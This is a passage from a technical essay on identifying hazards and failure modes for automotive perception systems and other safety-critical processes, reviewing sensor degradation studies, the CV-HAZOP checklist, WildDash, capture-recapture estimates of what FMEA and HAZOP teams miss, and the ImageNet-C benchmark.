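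The camera table has only one entry for image signal processing, the step that turns the sensor's raw readings into a picture, and it allows two values, normal or not normal. *Same Scene, Different Pipeline* (2026) tests how sensitive object detection is to this step alone by processing the same raw night-time images with 21 configurations, which vary the gain, gamma correction, colour saturation, noise filtering and edge enhancement. Engineers usually tune these settings for human eyes, even when the images are mainly for a detector.

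Whether differences in image decoding and resizing count as noise factors is debatable. A carmaker that installs one type of computer can fix the decoder and the resizing method, which makes them control factors, and can test the exact software it ships, but a supplier that sells one model to several carmakers can do neither. In both cases, a P-diagram drawn around the camera will leave out these differences because they arise after the image leaves the camera. A second diagram drawn around the neural network would probably include them.

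Robust design also works here. *SysNoise* reports that a ResNet-50 trained with one resizing method scored 76.6% with that method but as little as 72.1% with others. A model trained by switching at random among six methods scored between 75.8% and 76.4% with each of them, though this doesn't show how it would handle a seventh. General-purpose defences did less well. Data augmentation, which alters training images to make a model more robust, came in several forms, but none helped against every kind of difference. Adversarial training, which uses deliberately misleading images, often made results worse.

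### Setting the levels on real cars

In *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, a study for the US road safety agency NHTSA, Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of long-term damage to the sensors of driver assistance systems. They found no comprehensive list of such damage, so they made one from published research, interviews with manufacturers and their own experience. They left out rain and lighting because those are temporary and another study was covering them. They looked for real samples in repair shops and junkyards but found too little variety, so they made imitations, such as silicone sealant for tree sap and sandblasted plastic for heavy pitting and scratching. They first tested only extreme versions, then made the most harmful types at low, medium and high levels.

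The effect of a given level varied between cars. The team covered the radars of three cars with substances such as blacktop, spruce needles and steel-reinforced epoxy, then drove each car towards a soft dummy vehicle. The collision warning and automatic braking failed in six of the 14 conditions tested on the first car, but worked in all 15 on the other two. The first car reported a radar fault only after about three more tests, which took around 15 minutes. A list of levels drawn up for one car therefore can't simply be reused for another, even if the damage is identical.

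A higher level of a treatment did not always do more harm. In one car, the lane-detection system made more errors with the low and high levels of sealant than with the medium one. It also did better with the high level of shellac than with the low or medium levels. Stowe and colleagues suggest that the thickest shellac had fewer air bubbles and so distorted the light less. They made only one run per condition, so chance may account for some of these differences. But the bubbles are a good example of a factor that nobody listed and that can't be seen from the labels "low" and "high". In another car, the team skipped the higher levels of a treatment once a lower one had stopped the car from detecting any lanes, and they acknowledge that they may have missed similar results. A team that tests only the lowest and highest levels could also miss such results.

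Better measurements would help with some factors. The camera table gives windscreen distortion as normal, low or high. *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations* (2023) instead describes the distortion with Zernike coefficients, which are numbers that describe the shape of a light wave, and samples them at random from a range. The aim is to find an optical measurement that predicts how well a neural network will perform, so that a glass factory could check a windscreen without running the network. The paper also notes that teams can create a mismatch between training and use by training a network on images from a roof camera and then using it with a camera behind the windscreen.

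Weather is harder to define precisely. Sim4CAMSens, a British government-funded project that ran from 2023 to June 2025, collected sensor data in the laboratory, on proving grounds and over two winters in Scotland. According to TechWorks' *Sim4CAMSens project final report* (2026), the project developed methods to measure and simulate cameras, lidar and radar "under all conditions". The published measurements cover a narrower range. TechWorks' *The Effect of Snow on LiDAR Performance* (2026) analyses 30 seconds of heavy snow from February 2024. The lidar's average measured distance fell, partly because nearby snowflakes reflected the pulses, and the reflections were weaker. The snow was equivalent to more than 10 mm of rain per hour, which is above the limit of Chan's rain model.

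The snow appeared to affect a 1,550-nanometre lidar more than a 905-nanometre one. This is plausible because water absorbs more light at the longer wavelength, although the two devices may differ in other ways. If the finding is confirmed, wavelength is a control factor that alters the effect of snow.

The team kept the sensors and their targets still to limit the number of variables, according to TechWorks' *Why are we testing perception sensors in winter conditions* (2025). It recorded each sensor's signal in good weather and compared it with the signal in rain, snow or fog. The fixed setup makes the effect of the weather easier to isolate, but it rules out testing snow combined with vehicle motion, which is also on Chan's list. For the second winter, the team extended the test range from 80 to 200 metres and the season from three months to five, according to Claytex's *Sim4CAMSens*. The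 weather is harder to determine over a longer range. TechWorks' *Weather measurements for the winter test campaign* (2026) calls measuring the weather one of the project's biggest challenges, because the measurements are very uncertain and conditions vary so much over time and distance.

TechWorks' *LiDAR noise factor testing* (2026) describes indoor experiments on combined noise factors, with droplets of clear and muddy water placed directly on lidars. This is closer to wet-road conditions than deleting the dots from five lasers. TechWorks' *Report on noise factor analysis* (2026) reviews existing test methods for each type of sensor and for suites that combine them. Testing suites matters because a second sensor can make up for a degraded one. None of the radar treatments in the NHTSA study stopped adaptive cruise control from engaging, and Stowe and colleagues think the uncovered cameras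 were one likely reason. They degraded only one type of sensor at a time, so their tests don't show what happens when the same dirt covers both the radar and the cameras.

Safety ratings now include some of these factors too. In 2026 Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, added "robustness layers" to its crash-avoidance tests. These vary conditions such as the light, the clutter beside the road, and the speed and direction of the other vehicle. Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, fitted a production-grade camera and radar to a saloon car and measured how the layers affected each. Darkness greatly reduced how often the camera detected the target but hardly affected the radar. The camera also detected distant cars less often when they approached at a slightly different angle. Euro NCAP had classed that variation as a test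 of how the car decides to react and did not intend it to affect what the car can see, so here too a factor had an effect outside its assigned group.

Perez and colleagues could not test one layer, which changes the type or appearance of the other road user, because proving grounds use standard dummies designed to look real to cameras and radars. If a team changes a dummy's colour or shape and the camera then fails to recognise it, the reason may only be that the dummy now looks less real. The Warwick and York lists don't cover appearance either, because they start from the sensor. All 22 factors can be in their normal state, with good light and a clean, correctly aligned camera, when the person in front of the camera is wearing an unusual costume.

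## A hazard checklist for computer vision built from guide words

The lists for cameras and lidar start from a piece of hardware and depend on what experts remember going wrong with it. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues at the Austrian Institute of Technology tried to make the search more systematic. *CV-HAZOP* (2015) adapts a method from the chemical industry, the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A HAZOP team takes each parameter of a system in turn and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to it. In a chemical plant, applying "more" to pressure might make someone think of a burst pipe. The Austrian team preferred HAZOP to FMEA because it suits systems that people know little about at the outset, and because the guide words prompt ideas.

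Computer vision software, which extracts information from images, cannot be tested on every possible image. A greyscale picture of 640 × 480 pixels, each with 256 possible values, can take about 10⁷³⁹⁸¹¹ different forms. The team therefore wanted to group images by what makes them difficult, such as glare, and test examples from each group. In an article for ERCIM News, Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger describe the aim as selecting the right 100 km of driving instead of a million km.

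### From light to 947 entries

The team needed a model of vision that would fit any application, so it treated vision as information carried by light. Light leaves a source, travels through a medium such as air or fog, bounces off one or more objects and enters a camera, which converts it into data for an algorithm. Each step can lose or distort information, and the team defines a hazard as any circumstance that causes such a loss.

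The model has seven "locations": the light sources, the medium, the individual object, the relations between several objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. The team described them with 52 parameters. The medium's five parameters are transparency, colour spectrum, texture, wave properties such as polarisation, and particles. Of the 17 guide words, seven are standard in any HAZOP, five concern space, such as "close", and five concern time, such as "faster".

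That makes 52 × 17 = 884 combinations. Nine experts spent a year on them, according to Zendel and colleagues. At least three people covered each location and then compared their results. Some combinations mean nothing ("close" can't apply to a camera's electronics), while others have several meanings, so the list ended up with 947 entries. Three of them show how a guide word leads to a hazard:

| Location and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Consequence | Hazard |
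|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object, texture | No | The object has no texture | It looks uniform | Software comparing two images finds nothing to match |
| Several objects, positions | Spatial periodic | Similar objects stand at regular intervals | The same shape repeats across the image | Software mistakes one object for another |
| Camera optics, aperture | Where else | Reflections between lenses project the outline of the aperture | A ghost image appears | Software takes the ghost for a real object |

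A white wall is an example of the first and a railing of the second. The York camera list leaves out the third. Applying "where else" to the aperture means asking where else the light could go.

### The test on stereo vision

The team tried out the checklist on stereo vision, in which software works out distances from two cameras mounted side by side. It looks for the same point in both images and measures how far the point has shifted:

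distance = focal length × gap between cameras ÷ shift

With a focal length of 700 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, a shift of 10 pixels means a distance of 35 metres, and 12 pixels means about 29.

Six experts went through the 947 entries. They judged 552 irrelevant to stereo vision and 289 relevant, and they could not decide on the other 106 from images alone. They then searched three public datasets for the 289 relevant entries. The two Middlebury datasets show indoor scenes, and KITTI shows roads.

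| Dataset | Image pairs | Pairs with a marked hazard | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 19 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 17 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | 194 | 62 | 76 | 26% |

At least 122 of the relevant hazards appeared in none of the three datasets, which would contain only 167 between them even if they had no hazards in common. Most of the hazards that did appear involved too much or too little light, blank surfaces or hidden objects.

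The experts outlined the affected areas, and six stereo programs processed the images. Zendel and colleagues counted a pixel as wrong if the program's estimate of its shift was off by more than two pixels, then divided the error rate inside the outlines by the rate for the whole image. Across all 18 pairings of a program with a dataset, this ratio ranged from 1.05 to 2.23, with a median of about 1.6.

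Control masks helped rule out other explanations. One mask replaced each outline with a box of the same size in the same place, and another moved the box to a random place. The randomly placed boxes had roughly the same error rates as the whole image, so looking at a small patch does not in itself raise the error rate. The boxes in the original place had error rates close to those of the outlines, though usually somewhat lower.

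Both extremes, 1.05 and 2.23, come from KITTI, whose results are the least reliable. Counting errors requires the correct distances, which KITTI gets from a laser scanner. The scanner has trouble with many of the surfaces that confuse cameras, such as glass, mirrors and very dark materials. KITTI's correct distances cover 46% of the pixels overall but only 37% of those inside the outlines, compared with more than 90% for both Middlebury datasets. The pixels the scanner missed may well be the hardest ones. Middlebury alone gives ratios of 1.15 to 1.97, so the main finding doesn't depend on KITTI.

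The experiment is good evidence that the listed hazards are real, but it can't show that the list is complete, because the experts marked only areas that matched an entry. A test of completeness would start from the areas where the programs fail and check whether the list has an entry for each. The experiment also had no comparison group of experts who marked difficult areas without the checklist, so it isn't clear how much the guide words contributed.

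### From the checklist to test images

Two years later, the team repeated the exercise more strictly in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, 2017). Because analysts could interpret the same generic entry very differently, the team wrote down what an image must show to satisfy each one. They set aside most entries about time, merged duplicates and dropped conditions too extreme for the task, which left 117 entries for stereo vision. The two KITTI datasets that existed then contained 14 of these, or 12%, whereas the first study had found 26% in just one of them. A coverage figure therefore depends heavily on how finely a team divides its list.

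The coverage figure also counts fog and a cracked lens as one entry each, however often drivers meet them. A dataset that covers 70% of a checklist could therefore leave out the conditions in which people do most of their driving, so the figure can't be used to estimate how much real driving the dataset misses.

Together, the datasets in the 2017 study contained 48 of the 117 hazards, and 50 appeared in none. The other 19 apparently lacked ground truth, covered too small an area or divided the experts. Some of the missing 50 are fairly ordinary, such as dried mud on one of the two lenses. Ghost images, which the guide words had also identified, were missing too.

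In *WildDash* (2018), Zendel, Honauer and colleagues went on to build a dataset from the checklist. They collected dashcam videos from YouTube users around the world and chose frames that showed hazards. The software had to label every pixel as road, car, person and so on. The benchmark had only 141 ordinary images, too few to test each entry separately. It is also often hard to tell the cause of a problem from an image, since blur can come from motion or from poor focus. They therefore grouped the entries into ten clusters, such as blur, overexposure and particles (rain, snow and fog), and graded each image "none", "low" or "high" for every cluster.

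The score measures how well the software's labels overlap with the correct ones, from 0 to 100. A network trained on streets in Germany and Switzerland scored 63.8 on similar streets but only 15.4 on WildDash. Some of that drop must come from unfamiliar countries and cameras. For a network trained on a larger and more varied collection, the team calculated the effect of each hazard:

impact = 1 − min(low, high) / max(none, low)

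Each word stands for the score on images with that grade. For overexposure the scores were 32.2 (none), 23.5 (low) and 17.0 (high), so the impact is 1 − 17.0/32.2 = 0.47, the largest of the ten. Particles had the smallest, at 0.03. The network even scored higher on very blurred images (32.8) than on images without blur (31.0). Unlike the runs of an orthogonal array, these photographs differ in many other ways, which can hide a hazard's effect. The network scored 31.3 in cities and 24.5 on motorways, a larger relative drop than seven of the ten hazards caused.

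A later results table on the WildDash website ranks the hazards very differently. For three programs listed there, particles such as rain and fog lowered the score by 22% to 42%, and dirt, drops or reflections on the windscreen lowered it by 33% to 39%. Overexposure lowered it by 7% to 15%. A team that set its priorities by the first table would have put rain and fog last. The two tables do not contradict each other, because the programs, and probably the images, differ from those of 2018.

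WildDash also has 15 images outside the task, including an aquarium, an anthill and an upside-down street. Software should mark these as invalid, although correct labels for the upside-down street are also accepted. The best of three networks scored only 27.4, but its confidence was clearly lower on altered and out-of-scope images. Lower confidence could be used to warn that the system is outside its specification, even when nobody has listed the condition responsible.

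### When the camera and the lidar fail together

Carmakers often add a lidar to compensate when the camera fails. Suppose each sensor gives bad data 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail at once 0.01% of the time. If the lidar also fails in half the cases where the camera does, both fail 0.5% of the time, which is fifty times as often.

To look for such shared causes, Zendel, Huemer and colleagues extended the checklist to lidar in *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (2023). They added the laser emitter as a location, along with two parameters for joining separate measurements into one point cloud. Five experts produced 136 lidar hazards, each linked to an entry on the stereo list.

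Zendel and colleagues then looked for failures shared by camera and lidar in A2D2, a set of driving data from Audi. Its 41,000 frames were too many to search by eye, so they used the automatic hazard classifiers introduced in *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2022). The classifiers flagged 3,455 frames, and people checked the lidar data for each. Of 639 frames flagged for particles, 426 (two thirds) had degraded lidar data, in many cases because cars were throwing up spray on wet motorways. Of 2,691 frames flagged for overexposure, only 228 (8%) had degraded lidar data, largely because the overexposed part was often sky, where a lidar has nothing to measure. They did not check frames without a camera hazard, so there is no baseline. Still, two thirds is far too high to treat the lidar as an independent backup in spray.

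Their laboratory tests also showed that a single checklist entry can cover setups that give different results. Strong infrared lamps shining on an object had no noticeable effect on the lidar, but the same lamps pointed at the lidar left gaps in its data. The entry for a light source that is too bright covers both setups, so a team that tried only the first would have wrongly crossed it off.

### Setting limits by testing people

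The guide word "more" gives the direction of a change but not its limit. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) bases its limits on human eyesight. If a change to an image doesn't affect people's answers, it shouldn't affect the software's either.

By then the checklist had grown to 1,470 entries. Hu and colleagues kept 954, dropping those that a change to a single image can't represent, such as entries about the algorithm or about time. They then examined 50 ready-made image transformations, such as added frost or noise. Of these, 45 matched the checklist, and 31 of those could produce a continuous range of images. Several of the 31 often matched the same entry, so keeping one per entry left eight. They therefore tested fewer than 1% of the 954 entries.

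About 2,000 people saw images for a fifth of a second each and decided whether they contained a car. The study measured each change by the visible loss of quality, from 0 for none to 1, rather than by the software's own settings, because the same increase in brightness can ruin a bright photograph and improve a dark one. People's accuracy dropped significantly at 0.98 for blur, 0.84 for frost and only 0.48 for shifts in colour. Up to these limits, the software must be at least as accurate as on the original images. Its answers must also stay the same, whether or not they were right, up to a separate limit.

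These limits don't depend on the model under test, unlike the York grades for a scratched lens. But they describe what people can cope with, and real frost can be worse.

None of the 13 models tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but failing did not always mean a large loss of accuracy. When Hu and colleagues added random noise to the images, ResNet-50's accuracy fell by an estimated 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. To pass, the estimated fall plus 1.645 standard deviations must be zero or less. With that much uncertainty, ResNet-50 would have to be a full point more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones. It already scored 99.5% on clean images, so it could not have passed without a larger sample. The problem was serious for some models trained on small, low-resolution images, whose accuracy fell by up to eight points when the contrast changed.

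### How complete the checklist is

Zendel and colleagues set out to create an "exhaustive" checklist but write that it is "not considered final". Its growth from 947 to 1,470 entries supports the second statement. The procedure makes experts consider every named parameter with every guide word, but they may still miss some meanings of a pairing, and nothing prompts them to consider a parameter that nobody has named.

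The checklist is also limited by its model of vision, which starts from a scene with a known, correct interpretation and follows how light, lenses and electronics degrade it. The right answer stays fixed, as on a P-diagram. This did not hold for WildDash, which took its labels from a dataset focused on German cities. Even for a sharp, well-lit image, the team had to decide what to call a tuk-tuk. They chose "motorcycle", or "truck" if the vehicle is mainly for transporting goods.

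New kinds of object cause a similar problem. An object's parameters include texture, reflectance and transparency, but a pedestrian in an unusual costume may have ordinary values for all three. The guide word "other than", meaning complete substitution, could prompt an expert to think of unexpected objects, but it doesn't suggest which ones. WildDash has a cluster for uncommon versions of familiar things, but the team could fill it only with examples they happened to find.

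Combinations of hazards are also largely missing. The 289 stereo entries from the first study can be combined into 41,616 pairs. For the 2017 comparison, Zendel and colleagues preferred images with a single hazard, which makes it easier to trace a failure to its cause but reveals little about combinations such as mud on the lens at dusk. The lidar study also covers only regular operation and leaves out deliberate attacks.

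Zendel (2023), in *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, accepts that test data can never completely match the open world. The original plan for the checklist already allowed for this. The team expected to add entries from systems in operation as well as from testing, so some hazards would join the list only after a system had met them in use.

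## How much two expert teams miss when they list failures separately

The Austrian team's test on stereo vision could not show how many hazards its checklist lacked. One way to look for gaps is to have a second team list the same system's failures without seeing the first list. This doubles the work, and published examples are rare. Counting the failures on one list cannot replace this check, because even a long list can lack the failure that matters most. *Healthcare Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, a review of 163 articles, counts 9,564 failure modes, with one in the shortest list and 388 in the longest.

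### Two hospital teams and the same two antibiotics

In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) report that they knew of no earlier formal test of whether an FMEA's results are valid. In 2009 they recruited two teams of staff from different professions at two teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust. Each team carried out its own FMEA of how the hospitals prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin.

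*Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012), an essay on a website that offers training to medical laboratories, describes two expert teams that listed possible failures separately. Each team listed about 50, but only 17 were on both lists. The teams also disagreed about which five failures were the most important.

Shebl and colleagues then checked the results against other evidence. A researcher followed pharmacists on the wards for two weeks and spent two days in the laboratories. The main steps matched those the teams had mapped, so the teams knew how the process worked. The researchers also asked 56 other staff to comment, but only three replied, all senior doctors. One pointed out that the teams had left out checking for allergies and recording the patient's age and weight. These are basic omissions, although three replies are too few for a strong test.

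The trust's incident reports from January 2006 to January 2009 included 22 relevant incidents, and the teams had anticipated the type of failure in 13 of them (59%). Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein. Neither team listed omitted doses, although they were the most common type of incident and had already happened in the teams' own hospitals. Applying the HAZOP guide word "no" to the step of giving the drug would probably have brought them to mind.

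A team can also list a failure and still give it little attention. An FMEA team usually scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three scores to set priorities. Scores of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, and so do 8, 3 and 8. Raising the severity by one point gives 256 in the first case but 216 in the second. Shebl and colleagues object that such scores are ranks, so multiplying them is meaningless. The two teams used the scales very differently. Westgard reports that one team's multiplied scores added up to 1,165 and the other's to 4,518, for lists of about the same length.

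### Estimating what neither team found

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, tagging and releasing them, and counting how many tagged ones turn up in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for lists of failures.

Suppose team A lists 50 failures, team B lists 40, and 20 are on both lists. Team B has found 20 of A's 50, or 40%. If B is just as good at finding the failures that A missed, then B's 40 failures are 40% of all there are, and the total is 100. In general:

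total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

If one team lists 50 failures, the other lists 40, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 50 × 40 / 20 = 100. The teams have found 50 + 40 − 20 = 70 different failures between them, so about 30 remain that neither has found.

For the hospital teams, the formula gives 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 failures. Together they found 83 of these (56%), which is close to the 59% of incidents they anticipated. The agreement is probably luck, because the share of incidents anticipated also depends on how often each failure happens. Adding one entry, omitted doses, would have raised the number of incidents anticipated from 13 to 20 out of 22, but would hardly have changed the estimated number of missing entries. A list can therefore lack many failures and still cover most incidents, or include most failures and still miss most incidents.

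The estimate is too low if both teams find the same failures easy to spot. Suppose a system has 120 failures, 60 obvious and 60 obscure, and each team has an 80% chance of finding any obvious one and a 10% chance of finding any obscure one. On average, each team finds 48 + 6 = 54, and 39 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 75. The teams have found 69 between them, so they conclude that about six are missing, when 51 are. Failures that neither team could have thought of don't affect the calculation.

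The estimate can also be too high if the lists barely overlap, as may happen when one team consists of pharmacists and the other of software developers. But teams in the same field usually share training and documents, so their estimate is more likely to be too low. Asking two language models instead of two teams is cheap but has the same problem. If the models were trained on much the same text, they may well leave out the same failures, and a large overlap would then be poor evidence that the lists are complete.

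### Two techniques in an anticoagulation clinic

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, compared two techniques in a London service where pharmacists manage patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. One was SWIFT, the structured what-if technique, in which a facilitator asks what would happen if each step went wrong. The other was a version of FMEA adapted for healthcare. Two groups, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, attended separate workshops on the same day. They had the same facilitators and worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks.

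The SWIFT group found 61 risks in two hours, and the FMEA group found 72 in six. Two of the researchers then looked for risks that appeared on both lists. At first they agreed only moderately on which risks matched, so they added a category for partial matches. Seventeen of the 61 SWIFT risks had a full match on the FMEA list, 11 had a partial match and 33 had none. Sixteen of the 72 FMEA risks had a full match on the SWIFT list, 14 had a partial match and 42 had none.

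Potts and colleagues counted each partial match as half and estimated a total of 190 risks, of which the workshops had found about 110. The simple formula gives about 150 if partial matches count in full and about 265 if they don't count at all. The estimate therefore depends heavily on judgements such as whether one person's "failure to document" means the same as another's "failure to record reason".

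The groups differed over serious risks as well as minor ones. The FMEA group gave its highest risk rating to 12 of the risks it selected for further analysis. The SWIFT group found five of these in part and missed the other seven, including the risk of recording the wrong dose. Yet nine of the ten participants thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards in the patients' care.

Potts and colleagues also had the results of earlier safety work in the same service, including investigations of critical incidents, staff interviews and the minutes of its governance board. These pointed to communication with other services, especially family doctors, as a major problem, but both lists largely omitted it. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the clinic takes blood samples. Both groups also left out possible mismatches between the electronic record and the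 paper record that patients carry.

Much of this was due to the diagram, which covered only the work under the clinic's direct control. The most serious risks arose when patients moved between services, and both groups started from a diagram that left those moves out. The estimate of 190 can't correct for an omission both groups shared.

### Two companies competing for one contract

Professional safety engineers did considerably better in a UK defence study. In *Measuring Hazard Identification*, Caseley, Guerra and Froome compared the hazard lists of two companies competing to supply the Ministry of Defence with the same equipment for a vehicle or other mobile platform on land. Both companies worked from the same user requirements and safety standard, and used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. They spent 344 and 350 hours on three related safety tasks. Independent auditors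 compared the lists halfway through the assessment and at the end.

The table sets these results beside those from the hospitals and the clinic. For the clinic, it counts partial matches as half.

| Lists compared | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Different entries found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital FMEAs | 50 | 50 | 17 | 83 | 147 |
| Clinic, FMEA and SWIFT | 72 | 61 | about 23 | about 110 | 190 |
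| Defence, halfway | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| Defence, at the end | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

By the end, each company had found about 86% of the estimated total, and the formula implies that only one hazard was missed by both. But that estimated total, 47, is lower than the 56 different hazards the first auditor had counted halfway through, so the companies cannot simply have found more of the same set. They may have merged or dropped entries, or the second auditor, who had not seen the first comparison, may have been more willing to treat two entries as one. For example, one company listed "human error" where the other had separate entries for stress, poor training and poor manuals.

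Even these experienced engineers missed simple hazards. One company missed excessive vibration, and the other missed inadequate ventilation. The companies also disagreed about the severity of 12 of the 35 hazards that both listed. In two cases, one company rated the hazard negligible and the other rated it catastrophic. Caseley and colleagues found a reasonable explanation for most of the disagreements they investigated, such as one design containing more toxic materials.

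In earlier experiments by Suokas, HAZOP reportedly identified 71% of the hazards that appeared in accident reports. In one case the most experienced practitioner found the fewest hazards, so experience alone doesn't guarantee a better list.

### The claim of 80% overlap

The best results come from Process Improvement Institute, a US consultancy that sells hazard analysis. It describes experiments at several sites in which two equally expert teams each carried out a HAZOP of the same plant unit. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed only 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other found. If the teams' omissions were independent, both would miss 5% of 5%, or one major scenario in 400.

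The consultancy has a commercial interest in HAZOP's reputation. *Optimizing PHA-HAZOP while maximizing brainstorming* (Bridges and Massello, 2024) says it has done more than 8,000 hazard analyses under contract for over 300 clients. The paper gives no data for the overlap experiments, not even the number of scenarios, and doesn't define "overlap" or "major". It also attaches several conditions, including an experienced leader, experts from the unit itself and up-to-date drawings and procedures.

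Those conditions may explain part of the gap between this result and the hospital and clinic studies. A drawing of a chemical plant shows every pipe and valve, and the team asks the same questions about pressure, flow and temperature at each point. A diagram of a clinic shows what staff are supposed to do, but people can depart from it in many more ways. The clinic's participants had also never used these methods and had only a few hours, whereas a HAZOP of a large refinery unit can take 12 days.

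But good drawings do not guarantee agreement. *PHAs at Identical Plants* (Schmidt and Herbig, 2019) compared HAZOPs of two processes, each run at several sites, and found that a hazard was as likely to be recognised by only one site as by all of them. If three equally capable sites worked independently and all hazards were equally easy to see, this would mean that each site had about a 63% chance of recognising any given hazard, well below what the consultancy claims.

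*Results Matter* reports even less agreement. It compares HAZOP with Process Flow Failure Modes, a method that its author, MacGregor, promotes, in which the facilitator works through the drawings before the meeting and lists what could go wrong with each component. For one refinery unit, the HAZOP team listed 688 causes of trouble and the other method produced 1,470. After MacGregor removed the causes that were essentially the same on both lists, 95 remained on the HAZOP list and 1,024 on the other. The HAZOP covered only 446 of the other method's 1,470 causes, or 30%.

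MacGregor's figures also need caution for a reason besides the interest in the rival method. Many causes can lead to the same accident. If one team lists a stuck valve and another lists a failed pump, they have no cause in common, but both may have identified the risk of a burst vessel. The consultancy counted scenarios for its 5% figure, so its result contradicts MacGregor's less than it seems to. Still, the HAZOP team left out fires around the equipment altogether, which is hard to explain as a difference in counting.

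Two HAZOP teams can also agree because they both leave out the same part of the job. Process Improvement Institute states that 70–80% of major accidents happen outside routine operation, such as during start-up, shutdown or maintenance, but that more than 80% of the HAZOPs it has audited do not cover these periods properly. It considers this a much bigger problem than differences between teams. The institute is a consultancy that sells longer studies, so it has an interest in saying this, but *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations* (Rushton, Gowers and colleagues), which surveyed ten offshore operators in the 1990s, also found that some companies' procedures did not cover these periods adequately. If two teams study only normal operation, a large overlap between their lists does not indicate how many start-up failures they missed.

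Investigations have found that such omissions contribute to major accidents. MacGregor, citing Kaszniak's *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (2009), reports that failure to identify a credible cause was the most common contributing factor across 21 major US accidents that killed 39 people between 1998 and 2008. But accidents are more likely where a team has missed something, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often hazard analyses in general miss things.

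### Checking a list against a stated model

A team can check that its list contains every failure of a stated kind, though it can't prove that the list contains every possible failure. In *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2016) argues that this relative completeness is achievable. The team writes down an objective criterion, shows that it has found every hazard that meets the criterion, and then asks what the criterion leaves out.

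Ladkin's own method uses a vocabulary as the criterion. The team lists all the objects in the system, their properties and the relations between them, then works through every hazard it can describe in those terms. In the hospitals, the objects might include a nurse, a patient and a dose, with "gives" as a relation and the amount, time and route as properties of the dose. The team would then have to consider a nurse who doesn't give the dose, or a dose given by the wrong route. Those two hazards cover all nine incidents that the hospital teams failed to anticipate.

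Ladkin offers one example as evidence, taken from a book by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist, used formal analysis to show that the book's hazard analysis was incomplete. Jan Sanders then applied Ladkin's method and found features that Jackson had also missed. This is a good argument for checking lists against an explicit model, but it also shows that a careful analysis can still leave gaps.

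Even a HAZOP team that goes through every item may fail to recognise a cause or consequence of a deviation it has considered, as Rushton and colleagues point out. A checker can easily confirm that the team discussed "more pressure" in every pipe, but would find it much harder to confirm that the team thought of everything that could cause it.

Some parts of the result can be scored, however. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) proposes judging HAZOPs of oil and gas facilities by how completely they identify the safeguards, and reports improvement when companies repeated their studies. A company could use this measure to compare its HAZOPs, but a team could identify every safeguard on a plant and still miss a hazard that has none.

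Teams can apply the same idea to parts of an AI system. A program can check whether the York camera grids contain every permitted combination within each group, or whether a team has considered every pairing in CV-HAZOP. A chatbot's developers can list the file formats it accepts and the tools it can use, but they have no similar list of what people will ask it.

Ladkin's last step, asking what the criterion leaves out, is therefore essential. Decades earlier, Taylor (1981) similarly argued in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated. At one of MacGregor's sites, a natural gas well, the HAZOP team listed forest fires and hail because people who work at a site know its dangers. MacGregor's method produces far more causes but doesn't normally include these two.

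In the clinic, this step might have led the groups to ask what happens when patients move to another service. The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it didn't fit the structure of the analysis. Potts and colleagues recommend recording such issues instead of rejecting them as out of scope, and reviewing them regularly to see whether the scope should change.

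## Whether listed shifts match real ones: image corruptions and hospital records

An incomplete list does less harm if a system that handles the listed conditions also handles the ones nobody thought of. To check whether it does, researchers have to develop a system under one set of conditions and test it under another. They have often done this with image classifiers, programs that name the object in a photograph. Hospitals run a harsher version of the same test whenever they buy software developed on data from other hospitals' patients.

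### The ImageNet-C list

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) damaged its validation photographs in 15 ways to create ImageNet-C, which became a common test of robustness.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
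| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of every photograph. The rules discourage developers from training on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a classifier handles corruptions it wasn't trained on. Because the corruptions are so varied, Hendrycks and Dietterich expected better scores to indicate "general robustness gains".

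The score compares a network with AlexNet, an older and weaker one:

score for one corruption = 100 × (network's error rates at the five severities, added up) / (AlexNet's, added up)

If a network's five error rates on fog add up to 300 percentage points and AlexNet's add up to 400, the network's fog score is 75. The average score over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, and lower is better. ResNet-50's mean corruption error was 76.7, with scores of 57 for brightness and 89 for frosted glass.

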